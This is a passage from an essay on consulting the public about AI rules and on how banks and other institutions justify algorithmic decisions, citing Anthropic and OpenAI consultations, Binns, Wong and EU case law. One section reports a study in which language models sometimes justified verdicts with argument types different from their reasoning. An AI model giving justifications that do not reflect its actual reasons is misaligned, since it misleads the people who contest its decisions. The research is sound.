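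They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without the filter had produced poor data. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, as 58 percent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but a large minority had not. The filter would do more damage in a consultation on software that scores benefit claims, where people who never talk about AI may have the most at stake. Huang and colleagues recommend teaching participants about the technology in communities that have had little contact with it, which generally seems better than screening people out.

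A representative sample can include very few of the people a system affects most. Among 1,000 randomly chosen adults, only about ten will belong to a group that makes up one percent of the population. When a system makes decisions about a known set of people, a company can recruit them directly, much as Amsterdam consulted welfare recipients about a model for checking benefit applications.

Language also limits who can take part. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for the exercise it describes in *Collective alignment* (2025). Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they all had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Landemore partly answers complaints of this kind by pointing out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. That is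 a good reason to begin with an imperfect sample, provided the people left out can later change the result.

### What to ask them

Huang and colleagues used Polis, a website where participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

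The organisers still had considerable control over the agenda. They wrote 21 statements to start the process, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution, because participants in pilots without examples had been confused about what to propose. They then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. Most of this was probably tidying, but some of it limited what the public could ask for, as when they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" on the grounds that a model had no means of doing so. Huang and colleagues set their moderation criteria in advance and published the anonymised data, so outsiders can check how they used that control. A company that cares about procedural regularity should do at least as much.

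OpenAI asked about examples instead of principles. Its researchers chose prompts on which people might reasonably differ. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to twenty prompts and gave reasons. Using examples makes it much harder for participants to agree on a phrase while disagreeing about what it means. But participants saw only the situations that OpenAI had picked, and they judged each one separately. For instance, they could say whether they liked an erotic story without considering how to keep it from children.

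A ranking also does not show why someone prefers an answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot in nonsense words that there is a "flurk" in his "glooben". One answer asks him to rephrase in English. A longer one politely asks what the two words mean, and the person rating the answers preferred it. The rater wrote that the shorter answer sounded snarky and dismissive, but from the ranking alone, one might infer the principle that answers should be detailed.

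Bell and colleagues had a language model turn people's written reasons into candidate principles. They added general statements about how AI should behave from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. They did this because some dangers seldom come up in ordinary conversations, so people rating those conversations seldom mention them. Their software grouped similar principles, summarised each group and selected ten. For comparison, they produced a second list of ten using an older method that infers principles from rankings alone.

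The PRISM statements also have limits. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which analyses the same survey, notes that the answers averaged 40 words and that the median participant spent 13 minutes on the whole questionnaire of about 20 questions. It treats the answers as "top of mind" preferences, which recent news could easily have influenced. Such a survey falls short of Habermas's requirement that people be able to change their minds in response to one another.

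Several organisers have tried to provide for this. According to Landemore, Meta held online small-group discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022, and later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The lab compared the participants with control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that week's news.

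Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI system as a mediator with more than 5,000 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). In small groups, each participant wrote an opinion on a social or political question, and a language model drafted statements that it predicted the group would endorse. The participants criticised the leading draft and the model revised it. People generally preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. The researchers named the system the Habermas Machine, although the participants exchanged opinions only through the model. The experiment produced group statements on public questions rather than rules for an AI model.

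An AI mediator could also influence the answer. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values reflected in 25 leading models were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the World Values Survey. Such a model could bias thousands of summaries in the same direction, so someone needs to compare a sample with what people wrote.

### Combining their answers

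Habermas would have the participants talk until they agree. When a thousand people have to decide by a deadline, someone has to count their views instead, and the counting method can determine the result.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements, and their votes on other matters place 900 of them in one opinion group and 100 in another.

| Statement | Support in group one (900) | Support in group two (100) | Support overall | Product of the two groups' support |
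|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 20% | 74% | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

X has 740 supporters and Y has 600, so a majority count ranks X first. But multiplying each option's levels of support across the groups gives Y a score more than twice X's, which ranks Y first.

A majority count is fair in that every vote has the same weight, but the same 100 people can lose on every statement, and the count doesn't reflect how badly X would affect them. Multiplying the groups' percentages treats groups equally, whatever their size, and a statement that one group unanimously rejects scores zero. However, a voter in group two then has nine times as much influence on her group's percentage as a voter in group one has on his. Multiplication also protects a minority whatever its reasons. If the 100 oppose X because it forbids the hospital to put foreign patients last,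 their opposition should not count for much, and X probably belongs among the fixed limits rather than on the ballot.

Huang and colleagues multiplied the groups' levels of support, a method called group-aware consensus. Their software sorted participants by voting pattern into two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. They kept the statements with the highest scores, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent in each, and Y would have fallen far short. The team chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as Anthropic's own did, and not because of any theory of how much agreement is enough. Matching the number made the two constitutions easier to compare and the training less likely to fail.

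*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. That seems partly right. The method protects minorities that vote alike, but members of a religious or ethnic minority may be split between the two opinion groups, where their votes have little effect on the averages.

The number of groups can also change the result. Suppose the software in the example had divided the 900 people into four groups, with 80 percent support for X and 60 percent for Y in each. Multiplying across all five groups gives X about 0.082 and Y about 0.078, so X is back in first place although nobody has changed a vote. An organiser who dislikes a result could rerun the sorting until a better one appears, much as an official could rerun a lottery. As with the lottery, the remedy is to publish the method, including how it sets the number of groups, before the votes come in.

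A third option is to allocate the principles in proportion to each group's size, so that the 900 would choose nine out of ten and the 100 would choose one. Bell and colleagues used a proportional method to group the PRISM statements so that less common values would be kept. But they then picked the final principles by how similar the statements in each group were, which could leave out a small group.

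Strict thresholds favour statements that nobody could object to. One participant in the American exercise proposed that "AI should be respectful", and the team turned this into an instruction to choose the most respectful response. Two people can both vote for that and still disagree about whether a respectful chatbot would tell a user that his business plan is hopeless. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and took it as a sign of common ground, but vague wording would have produced the same pattern. They acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, where much of the disagreement probably lies.

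OpenAI's results somewhat ease this doubt, because its participants ranked actual answers. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to its Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the consensus therefore seems to hold when people judge specific examples. But the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so its agreement with people cannot be credited entirely to the Model Spec.

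### What the company has to do with the result

In the American experiment, Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seed the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour rather than forbidding bad behaviour.

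The two models performed almost identically in tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model was also more likely to decline to give political opinions. These results fit the differences between the constitutions, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out the same gap a year later. Without such a measure, participants can't tell whether a principle they got into the constitution has had any effect.

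However, the model was an experiment, and taking part gave the public no lasting role. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. By Landemore's account, a small internal team wrote it with input from Claude and a handful of outside experts, but not from Claude's users. She is also disappointed with OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, a 2023 programme that she advised. It funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public, but in her view it never led to anything on the scale OpenAI could have supported.

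OpenAI revised the guidance on political content in its Model Spec as a result of its 2025 exercise, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets a model write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech addresses a broad audience. It still forbids messages designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups. It also still restricts erotica, though the company was exploring an adult mode.

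OpenAI said it turned some proposals down because people who judge one answer at a time do not consider what happens when millions of people can order tailored propaganda. This is a good reason, and many of the participants might accept it if they heard it. But the company alone decided when such reasons applied. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, so the public had least influence over the rules that users cannot override. And it did not show participants its final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

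Going back to the people affected is important because they apparently care about what a list of principles covers as a whole, which votes on separate statements can't measure. Bell and colleagues showed their two lists to 51 people, and 41 personally preferred the one that drew on reasons and general values. But when another 50 people rated principles from the lists one at a time, their agreement did not differ significantly between the two. The preference doesn't show that asking for reasons helped, because the preferred list also included the PRISM material, and many participants praised it for addressing safety, ethics and fairness.

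Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each list. The two models scored about the same on standard tests, but their responses to 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour differed. The researchers judged that 11 percent of the first model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37 percent of the second's. No participant had seen the principles while the software was selecting them, so the researchers call their lists candidates, which the people concerned should discuss and ratify before anyone relies on them.

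Ratification can be quick and inexpensive. According to an abstract in the Living Library, a digest of governance research, one project wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Over 1,500 Americans discussed each topic, a language model drafted clauses from their points of agreement, and experts and the public revised them before a final vote. The process took two weeks and cost around $10,000, and between 75 and 81 percent supported the results. A company could therefore afford such a vote, but the project doesn't show whether any company would follow the result.

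Most newer proposals try to take the decision away from the company. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests a People's AI Constitution Council. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her earlier plan relied on the companies to run the first round because only they could reach a billion people quickly. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that published a white paper in 2026, wants community assemblies to have a place in international negotiations. Independence would keep companies from controlling the agenda, but an assembly is easier to ignore than a company's own survey if no company or government has promised to heed it. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI now lets tens of thousands of people deliberate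 together, but that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern the process.

Involving the people affected probably has a better chance of making a real difference in smaller institutions. People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* describes six universities that let students help make their rules on AI. The students are easy to find, and the university can adopt what they propose.

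A consultation can count even if participants don't have full control. Before consulting anyone, a company can publish which rules are open to change, how much support a proposal needs to be adopted, and who may overrule the result. Afterwards, it can explain why it rejected any popular proposals, giving reasons that the people who made them could accept, and put the finished text to a vote. An outsider could then check whether the company kept its word, which is impossible if it promised only to listen.

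### When to ask again

An advantage of the yearly review in the 2021 proposal is that the company cannot postpone it when it expects to lose. But the technology may change significantly in less than a year. When Huang and colleagues removed the statement about reporting illegal activity, they could reasonably say that a model had no way to report anything. An AI agent with access to e-mail can, so the question they set aside is now practical and contentious. A significant new ability should prompt a review of the relevant principles, even if the yearly review is not yet due.

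OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the Spec as evolving and says that the company is still investing in collective alignment. OpenAI can revise its rules much more often than it can assemble a thousand people, so most changes will happen between consultations. A company in this position could make minor changes immediately and submit them to the next panel, but hold back any that would weaken a protection participants had voted for.

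Landemore's plan relies on later review to make up for a hasty start. A quick global consultation, run through AI models, would produce an interim text within months. Participants would then revise it in online discussions, and eventually citizens' assemblies in many countries would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace it. But the interim text could become permanent, because by then companies will have trained their models on it. An expiry date would help, since companies would have to win agreement again to keep their principles, instead of keeping them until someone objects.

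Each review also needs some new participants. People who helped write the principles may be inclined to defend them, and a panel from two years ago will not include anyone the product has begun to affect since then. Repeating some of the old questions word for word would show whether opinions have changed or only the panel's membership has, particularly if some of the original participants answer them too.

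## Giving reasons that people who disagree can accept

Even if a bank consults widely about its lending principles, most of the people it later refuses a loan will not have taken part. They can still ask why it refused them, and Binns's account of public reason is mainly about what should happen when they do not accept the bank's reasons.

### The bank and the applicant

In Binns's example of a refused loan, the bank can tell the applicant where its data came from, how often the model errs in each direction, why it chose its cut-off, and what it has done to prevent discrimination. It might add that its machine-learning methods have worked well before, or that its psychometric test rests on rigorous science. Binns also imagines a more fanciful case in which the bank appeals to divine providence.

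The applicant may think that a method's past success is weak evidence about her, or that nobody should lose a loan because of how other people behaved. The bank's replies may be reasonable and still not convince her, and then somebody's standards have to prevail. If the bank's standards prevail, it is judging its own decisions, and accountability may become what Binns calls a "ritualised compliance procedure". If the applicant's standards prevail, she can veto even the most accurate and responsible system, and the next applicant can veto its replacement.

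Binns proposes public reason as a way to settle the disagreement without relying on either side's private standards. He applies it to the bank's factual claims as well as its moral ones. Suitable principles might include equal basic liberty and equality of opportunity.

Applicants have to meet the same standard. Suppose landlords in a town have long favoured tenants of one religion, and a rental agency removes this bias from the records it uses to train a scoring system. A man of the favoured religion now finds it harder to rent a flat. To win a complaint, he would have to argue that his religion entitles him to preference, and people of other religions have no reason to agree. If the agency had left the bias in, it could not have excused the scores by saying that the software had learned them from real landlords.

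The standard does not apply to some choices. Dating sites, for example, match people by gender and sexuality without an outcry about discrimination. Binns suggests that existing debates about public reason and private conscience can help settle less obvious cases, where personalisation starts to become discrimination.

The bank may object that it already obeys discrimination law, which a legislature has debated and passed. Binns replies that legislators cannot foresee everything a scoring system may do, and that a breach may stay hidden until someone makes the bank explain and justify its system. Having to do so also makes the bank state its goal and the limits on how it may pursue that goal. He sees accountability as an extra layer of enforcement on top of the existing law.

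A harder problem is that the bank may not know how its model arrived at the score. Binns points out that many systems use fairly simple models, and that researchers have ways of explaining particular results from complicated ones. If the bank can say only that a neural network produced the score, people may decide that its justification fails by default. But a system's goal sometimes matters more than its mechanism. For example, someone who uses a search engine may care more about whether it favours popular or authentic pages than about how it ranks them.

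### A test for the bank's reasons

Disagreements about facts can cause the same deadlock as disagreements about values. Binns takes an example from a European court case. Women may on average be more responsible drivers, but not because they are women. The cause might be a psychological trait more common among women. An insurer that relies on the correlation will charge a reckless woman less than a careful man, and he may reasonably object that it has judged him by something irrelevant. Binns suggests that an insurer could rely on a causal link if it is what Rawls calls a plain truth, meaning one that citizens generally accept or can find out for themselves. The insurer would have a much weaker case for relying on a pattern that only its model can detect.

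Always requiring a proven cause would be too strict, because few credit scores could meet that standard. A record of missed payments may not cause the next missed payment, but most people can see why a lender would consider it.

Binns leaves the exact content of the common standards open, so a bank could not apply his account as it stands. It can become a rough test if the bank writes out its reason in full, before it starts using the system, and checks each part:

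1. What is the rule for, and what may the bank not do in pursuit of that goal?
2. Could someone who distrusts the bank check its factual claims by methods that people generally accept?
3. Does the moral part of the reason depend on a belief, or an interest of the bank's own, that a reasonable applicant need not share?
4. Could the applicants who do worst under the rule accept the reason, given the other rules that the bank could have chosen?

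A rule based on repayment history probably passes. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, anyone can compare the rule's predictions with what borrowers later did, and accurate lending keeps credit affordable for other customers. People with no repayment history do badly under the rule, so the fourth question might lead the bank to accept rent payments as evidence too.

The rule about capital letters passes the first two questions, because the correlation with repayment may be real and an outsider could confirm it. It fails the third because a reasonable applicant need not accept that capitalization is a fair ground for refusing credit. "It makes us more money" also fails the third question. It may be true and easy to check, but it gives the applicant no reason to accept the refusal.

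### Shared reasons and converging reasons

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for everyone to accept a rule. Quong defends the consensus view, that people must be able to accept the same reason for it. On the convergence view, which Gaus defends, each person needs some good reason of her own, and the reasons can differ. Rawls combines elements of both. He expects people to arrive at a conception of justice from their own moral or religious starting points, but wants them to argue about important political questions in terms they share.

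Suppose a bank promises to ignore what its customers buy at pharmacies. A doctor supports the rule because patients might otherwise avoid buying medicine. A libertarian supports it because people's purchases are nobody else's business, and the bank's statistician supports it because the data are too noisy to be useful. On the convergence view, their agreement is enough to justify the rule, even if each thinks the others' reasons are mistaken.

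Convergence makes it easier to agree on a rule because people don't have to set their deepest convictions aside. But the agreement may not last, since the statistician will change sides if the data improve. If the bank asks about gym memberships, the libertarian will object but the doctor may not, so their agreement about pharmacies gives the bank little guidance. Convergence can also make agreement harder, because private reasons can defeat a rule as well as support one. A customer whose faith forbids lending at interest would have grounds to reject every rule for scoring interest-bearing loans.

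The bank might also give each audience a reason that the audience wants to hear but that the bank did not act on. For example, it might tell the doctor that it made the rule for patients' health when it only wanted to get rid of noisy data.

Convergence therefore probably suits drafting general principles, where people with different outlooks need only agree on a text. Shared reasons are better for explaining individual refusals, because an applicant who appeals and the panel that hears her need one set of reasons they can both examine.

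### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels and James Sabin addressed a similar problem in health care. No country can afford every treatment for everyone, people reasonably disagree about whose claims come first, and the principles they share are too general to settle particular cases. Daniels and Sabin therefore looked for conditions under which a patient refused a treatment would have sufficient reason to accept the decision as fair. They called these conditions accountability for reasonableness.

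Pak-Hang Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, applies their framework to algorithms. Definitions of fairness conflict, much as claims on a health budget do, and the choice of one favours some groups over others. Wong concludes that the choice is political before it is technical. For a bank, the four conditions would work roughly as follows:

- **Publicity.** The bank publishes its choice of fairness measure and its reasons. Wong adds that it must explain in plain language what the system does and which groups stand to gain or lose, and regards the system as illegitimate if it fails to.
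- **Relevance.** The bank relies only on reasons that "fair-minded" people, who want terms they can justify to one another, would accept as relevant. One way to check is to include a broad range of the people affected.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge decisions, and the bank changes its policy when new evidence or arguments warrant it.
- **Enforcement.** A public regulator makes sure that the bank meets the other three conditions.

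Publicity lets outsiders see whether the bank treats similar cases alike, but it does not settle the argument. The company behind COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend, explained its idea of fairness and its reasons after the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. The two still disagreed, but Wong thinks the exchange helped people understand what was at stake.

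Relevance is the weakest condition, because Daniels and Sabin never define "fair-minded". They compare fair-minded people to footballers who accept the rules because the rules make for a better game, but this comparison doesn't help much when people disagree about which game to play. Wong turns to a replacement from the philosopher Gabriele Badano, who asks decision-makers to look for reasons that each reasonable person could accept. Since every rule produces winners and losers, this means choosing the rule that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable.

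Suppose that 1,000 applicants would all repay their loans, and that 100 of them are recent immigrants with short credit histories. The first rule wrongly refuses 5 percent of the established residents (45 people) and 60 percent of the immigrants (60 people), or 105 people in all. The second wrongly refuses 12 percent of the established residents (108 people) and 25 percent of the immigrants (25 people), or 133 in all. Although the first rule makes fewer mistakes, Badano's condition favours the second, because the people with the strongest complaint are wrongly refused 25 percent of the time under the second rule and 60 percent under the first.

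On Badano's view, the bank could not overrule the immigrants merely by pointing to the smaller total, because overall efficiency is an impersonal reason and does not outweigh the claims of the most vulnerable. This seems right in the example, but less clear if there were a million established residents, because the second rule would then wrongly refuse 70,000 more of them to spare 35 immigrants. A bank that adopts the condition should say whether the number of people affected ever matters.

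Wong also insists that people exchange reasons. One research team asked members of the public to vote on which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use, and then designed the algorithm to match the result. Wong finds this inadequate because nobody had to answer anyone else's argument. The same objection applies to any consultation that only counts votes.

### Explaining one decision or justifying the system

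European law gives people in the applicant's position a right to an explanation, and a dispute over a phone contract has clarified what that right includes. A mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how this had happened, the agency gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight and claimed that the rest was a trade secret.

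An Austrian court found in 2019 that a credit agency had not told a woman enough about its automated assessment of her. Vienna's city council declined to enforce the ruling, and the dispute over enforcement eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, mainly so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

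The agency cannot withhold the information just by citing a trade secret either. It must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against hers. Austria may not have a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at risk. The following month, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the judgment.

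The words "actually applied" secure part of what procedural regularity requires, because an account of some other procedure would not satisfy them. The agency has to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable score it had sent to CK. But an explanation that meets the Court's standard may still fail to justify the refusal.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people need a justification for an AI system's decision more than an explanation of it. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A man who gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection has a motivating reason but not a good normative one, since he could see his doctor without putting anyone at risk. An appeal court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not try to find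 out what the judge was thinking.

Software that claims to explain a complicated model usually fits a simpler model to its behaviour around a single case. The simpler model may not match the original elsewhere, so an explanation that fits one applicant may be wrong for the next. Babic and colleagues regard such explanations as rationalisations. They argue that a patient near the bottom of a kidney waiting list should instead hear how the ranking reflects need, the chance of success and equal treatment. They conclude that people can trust a model that nobody understands if it is reliable and justifiable.

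That goes too far. Babic and colleagues describe a transparent algorithm for ranking kidney patients that uses sensible criteria but marks down anyone who drives a red sports car, to show that understanding does not always produce trust. Patients who learned of this would rightly stop trusting it. But if nobody could see how the algorithm worked, its results might look fair overall, and the hospital could keep giving sound reasons for a ranking that partly depended on patients' cars. The comparison with judges also has a limit, as the paper concedes in a footnote, because an appeal court would want to know if a judge had taken a bribe.

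In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk asks who gains power when governments explain their decisions. The kind of explanation the Court suggested, which tells people what would have changed the result, can help them get what they want, but it can also give the state power over them. If a child-protection system told parents to move house or get mental health treatment, they would have little choice but to comply, without knowing whether the advice made sense. Full technical disclosure would instead make the public depend on experts to interpret it, and those experts often work for the companies that built the system.

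Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems, and distinguishes five things that they could justify. In a case like CK's, the corresponding questions would be:

1. Why was this result appropriate for her?
2. Is the rule that produced it a good one?
3. Why does the system aim at this target, such as avoiding missed payments, and not another?
4. How did its makers train it, and how well does it meet the target?
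5. What does it do to society, for instance by shutting some districts out of ordinary contracts?

Most technical explanations deal with the first two questions. Pamuk would concentrate on the other three, because they concern choices for which someone can be held responsible. Her opening example is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025, which uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and the students did not see the evidence. A list of phrases to avoid might have helped the next student keep her visa, but it would not have shown that the government was right to judge students this way.

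However, CK's case shows why people need answers to the individual questions too. She would not have learned from even the best defence of credit scoring that the score she received differed from the assessment that counted against her. A lender should probably publish a justification of its system and have an accurate explanation ready for each person it refuses, so that they can tell whether their complaint is about the rule or about their own file.

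### Objections and replies

A bank could abuse the word "reasonable" by dismissing anyone who rejects its reasons as unreasonable, and so never lose an argument. The word therefore has to describe how people treat one another, not what they conclude, and someone other than the bank has to apply it. Even then, Wong warns, a demand for reasons can exclude people who do not present their views as arguments. A mother who tells an appeal panel what happened to her family after a refusal may state no principle, but she has given the panel something to consider. Wong suggests looking to the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who would include stories and rhetoric in public discussion.

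Shared reasons may also fail to settle which rule to use. Everyone at the bank may accept equality of opportunity and still disagree about whether it favours the first or second rule for immigrants. Public reason then only narrows the choice, by excluding rules that nobody could defend to the people affected. The bank can choose among the remaining rules using a fair procedure it announced in advance.

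Philosophers have long argued that public reason may fail its own test, which is that all reasonable people must be able to accept a principle. Some thoughtful people reject public reason, for example because they believe a government should act on the true morality whether or not everyone can accept it. Defenders can reply that the test applies only to rules that bind people, and that the requirement to justify those rules is not itself such a rule. This reply is less convincing once a regulator enforces the requirement. Defenders can also define reasonable people as those who accept the requirement, but that makes the argument circular. It seems more honest to admit that public reason, like Gabriel's case for fair process, starts from a moral commitment to people as free and equal, which it cannot prove.

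A more practical worry is that common morality may be unjust. Most people in a society may agree on a principle that wrongs some of its members, and a bank that appeals to the principle would then repeat the wrong and consider it justified. One critic of Binns therefore wants each generation to audit the moral assumptions behind its algorithms. Public reason partly avoids the problem, because its test is what people could accept as free and equal persons, which may differ from what most of them believe. In practice, however, the people who apply the test will tend to mistake their own assumptions for common ground. This makes the audit a good idea, but the auditors will need moral standards too, and will have to justify them to people who disagree.

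*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), published in the philosophy journal *Bioethics*, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that the leading accounts of algorithmic bias assume some form of egalitarianism, and also assume that any act that contributes to an unjust situation is wrong. Reasonable people dispute both assumptions. Calling an algorithm biased also demands that someone fix it or compensate its victims, so the paper argues that the accusation imposes a contested morality on people who have no reason to accept it. The paper offers a different conception of bias, which it presents as publicly justifiable.

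If the argument is right, it rules out fewer complaints than it might seem to. The Dutch families whom the tax authority suspected because of their nationality did not need an egalitarian theory to object, since their treatment was unfair on almost any view. The argument has more force against the claim that a lender must approve every group at the same rate. But a lender that leaves unequal rates in place is also acting on a view about justice, and must give a reason for that view too.

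Pamuk argues against Binns that a rational standard beyond political argument turns citizens into passive recipients of justifications. She prefers a practice in which officials may give partisan reasons, as long as these are intelligible, and the public questions the officials and can impose sanctions. Binns does give the applicant the power to reject a justification, but he says little about who would hear the objection. Daniels and Sabin's appeal and enforcement conditions would help fill that gap. Partisan reasons seem more acceptable from an elected government, which voters can remove, than from a bank.

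Some legal theorists go further and doubt that an automated decision can count as a public one. On their view, an official's decision binds citizens because she makes it in their name and takes responsibility for it. Software can do neither, and adding good reasons afterwards would not change that. One could reply that officials can adopt a rule as their own, defend it, and reverse its results when they are wrong. But to do so they must understand the reasons for the rule, and the Dutch civil servants had only a score. The theorists' objection has little force against a private lender, which never claimed to act in the public's name.

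### Whether the stated reason was the real one

A company may want to let an AI system write its justifications. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested how well nine language models could defend their own moral verdicts. They chose 200 dilemmas with no clearly right answer, so they scored the quality of each defence rather than the verdict.

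For each dilemma, the researchers separated the reasoning a model produced before its verdict from the justification it then gave the reader. A second model identified the type of argument in each text, using a standard catalogue of argument patterns such as the argument from consequences and the argument from an established rule. Each pattern comes with critical questions that expose its usual weaknesses. The model under test had to answer these questions, and two judge models scored whether its claims were believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. In 89.6 percent of cases, the judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest.

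When judges assessed the models' defences, they found at least one failure in 18.2 percent of their assessments, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of these. The arguments were nearly always relevant, and those that failed usually gave too little support for their conclusions. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more hedging words and more open self-doubt. Under questioning, the models tended to weaken their claims but seldom contradicted themselves.

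Henselmans and colleagues qualify this finding by noting that backing down counts against a debater, but may be right when someone owes an explanation to a person who can answer back and has a point. The dilemmas included no such person. A bank's system that concedes nothing to an applicant would do well on this test but might still treat her badly.

It is more troubling that the models sometimes justified a verdict with a different type of argument from the one they had used in their reasoning. This happened in about 20 percent of the dilemmas for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest rate, and 42 percent for Llama 3.3, the highest. These figures cover eight of the models and exclude GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is encrypted. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 percent of the reasoning and 16 percent of the justifications, so a reader who saw only the justifications would have overestimated how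 much the models relied on consequences. The justifications were also slightly harder to defend than the reasoning.

Some of these differences may be labelling errors, since a single model classified every argument. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers also had only the provider's summary of the reasoning, which may be inaccurate. Even a model's full written reasoning is not a reliable record of what produced its answer. The study does not show that the models were lying, and changing the type of argument is much less serious than giving a deliberately misleading explanation. People also make a decision for one reason and defend it with another, sometimes because they have thought of a better argument.

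Rawls nevertheless expects citizens to believe sincerely in the reasons they offer one another on fundamental political questions. It is unclear whether a language model believes anything, but it still makes sense to require the company using one to give the actual reasons for its decisions. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income is unstable, and she proves that her income is steady. If that was the real reason, the bank should reconsider. But if the system relied on her address, her proof won't change the decision, and she will have wasted her one appeal.

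Babic and colleagues could answer that the refusal was still justified if good reasons supported it. That may be true of the single decision, but the applicant also needs to know which facts would change it, and she cannot learn that from a sound argument the system did not use. The bank can change the fact it cited and run the application again to see whether the result changes, without examining the model's supposed beliefs. If the result stays the same, the bank should not have cited that fact alone as the reason. A justification written by a language model needs the same check, because a fluent, well-argued text is not evidence that the system followed the reasons in it.

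## Turning a principle into a measurable standard

A bank can have a good reason for its lending principle and still not know whether its software follows that principle. If the principle is that people who would repay deserve an equal chance of a loan, someone has to decide how to identify those people, how big a gap between groups is too big, and what the bank will do if it finds a gap that large.

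### Seven steps

Morley and colleagues call for a set procedure here but only sketch it. The developers define each principle for the context, choose from tools that have proved effective, and document in public why they made each decision, when, and who made it. One way to fill in the sketch is:

1. Say what the principle means for this product, including whom a mistake would hurt and how badly.
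2. List the measures that could stand for that meaning.
3. Work out which measures conflict.
4. Choose one, or rank several.
5. Write down the reason for the choice, and the reason for rejecting each alternative.
6. Set a threshold that counts as failure, and say what happens then.
7. Fix a date for review.

The steps stay the same across projects, but the definition, the measure and the threshold may all change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of how the measure might vary. If a screening test only triggers a second look, the main danger is missing someone, so developers may want the test to miss the same share of real cases in every group. If a court uses a score to decide whom to detain, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, so equal false-positive rates matter more. A doctor who applies one cut-off to all patients needs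 calibration, meaning that a given score implies the same risk whichever group the patient belongs to.

According to the review *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), the challenge that researchers who study fairness in software mention most is that fairness depends on the context of the decision.

The company should complete the first six steps before it tests a model. Otherwise, it can pick whichever measure makes the system look best. Finding the conflicts in step three requires only past data about the groups, such as how many people in each have repaid their loans.

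### Two groups of borrowers

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 800 would repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 500 would. In each group, its model approves 90 percent of the people who would repay, and 90 percent of the people it approves do repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
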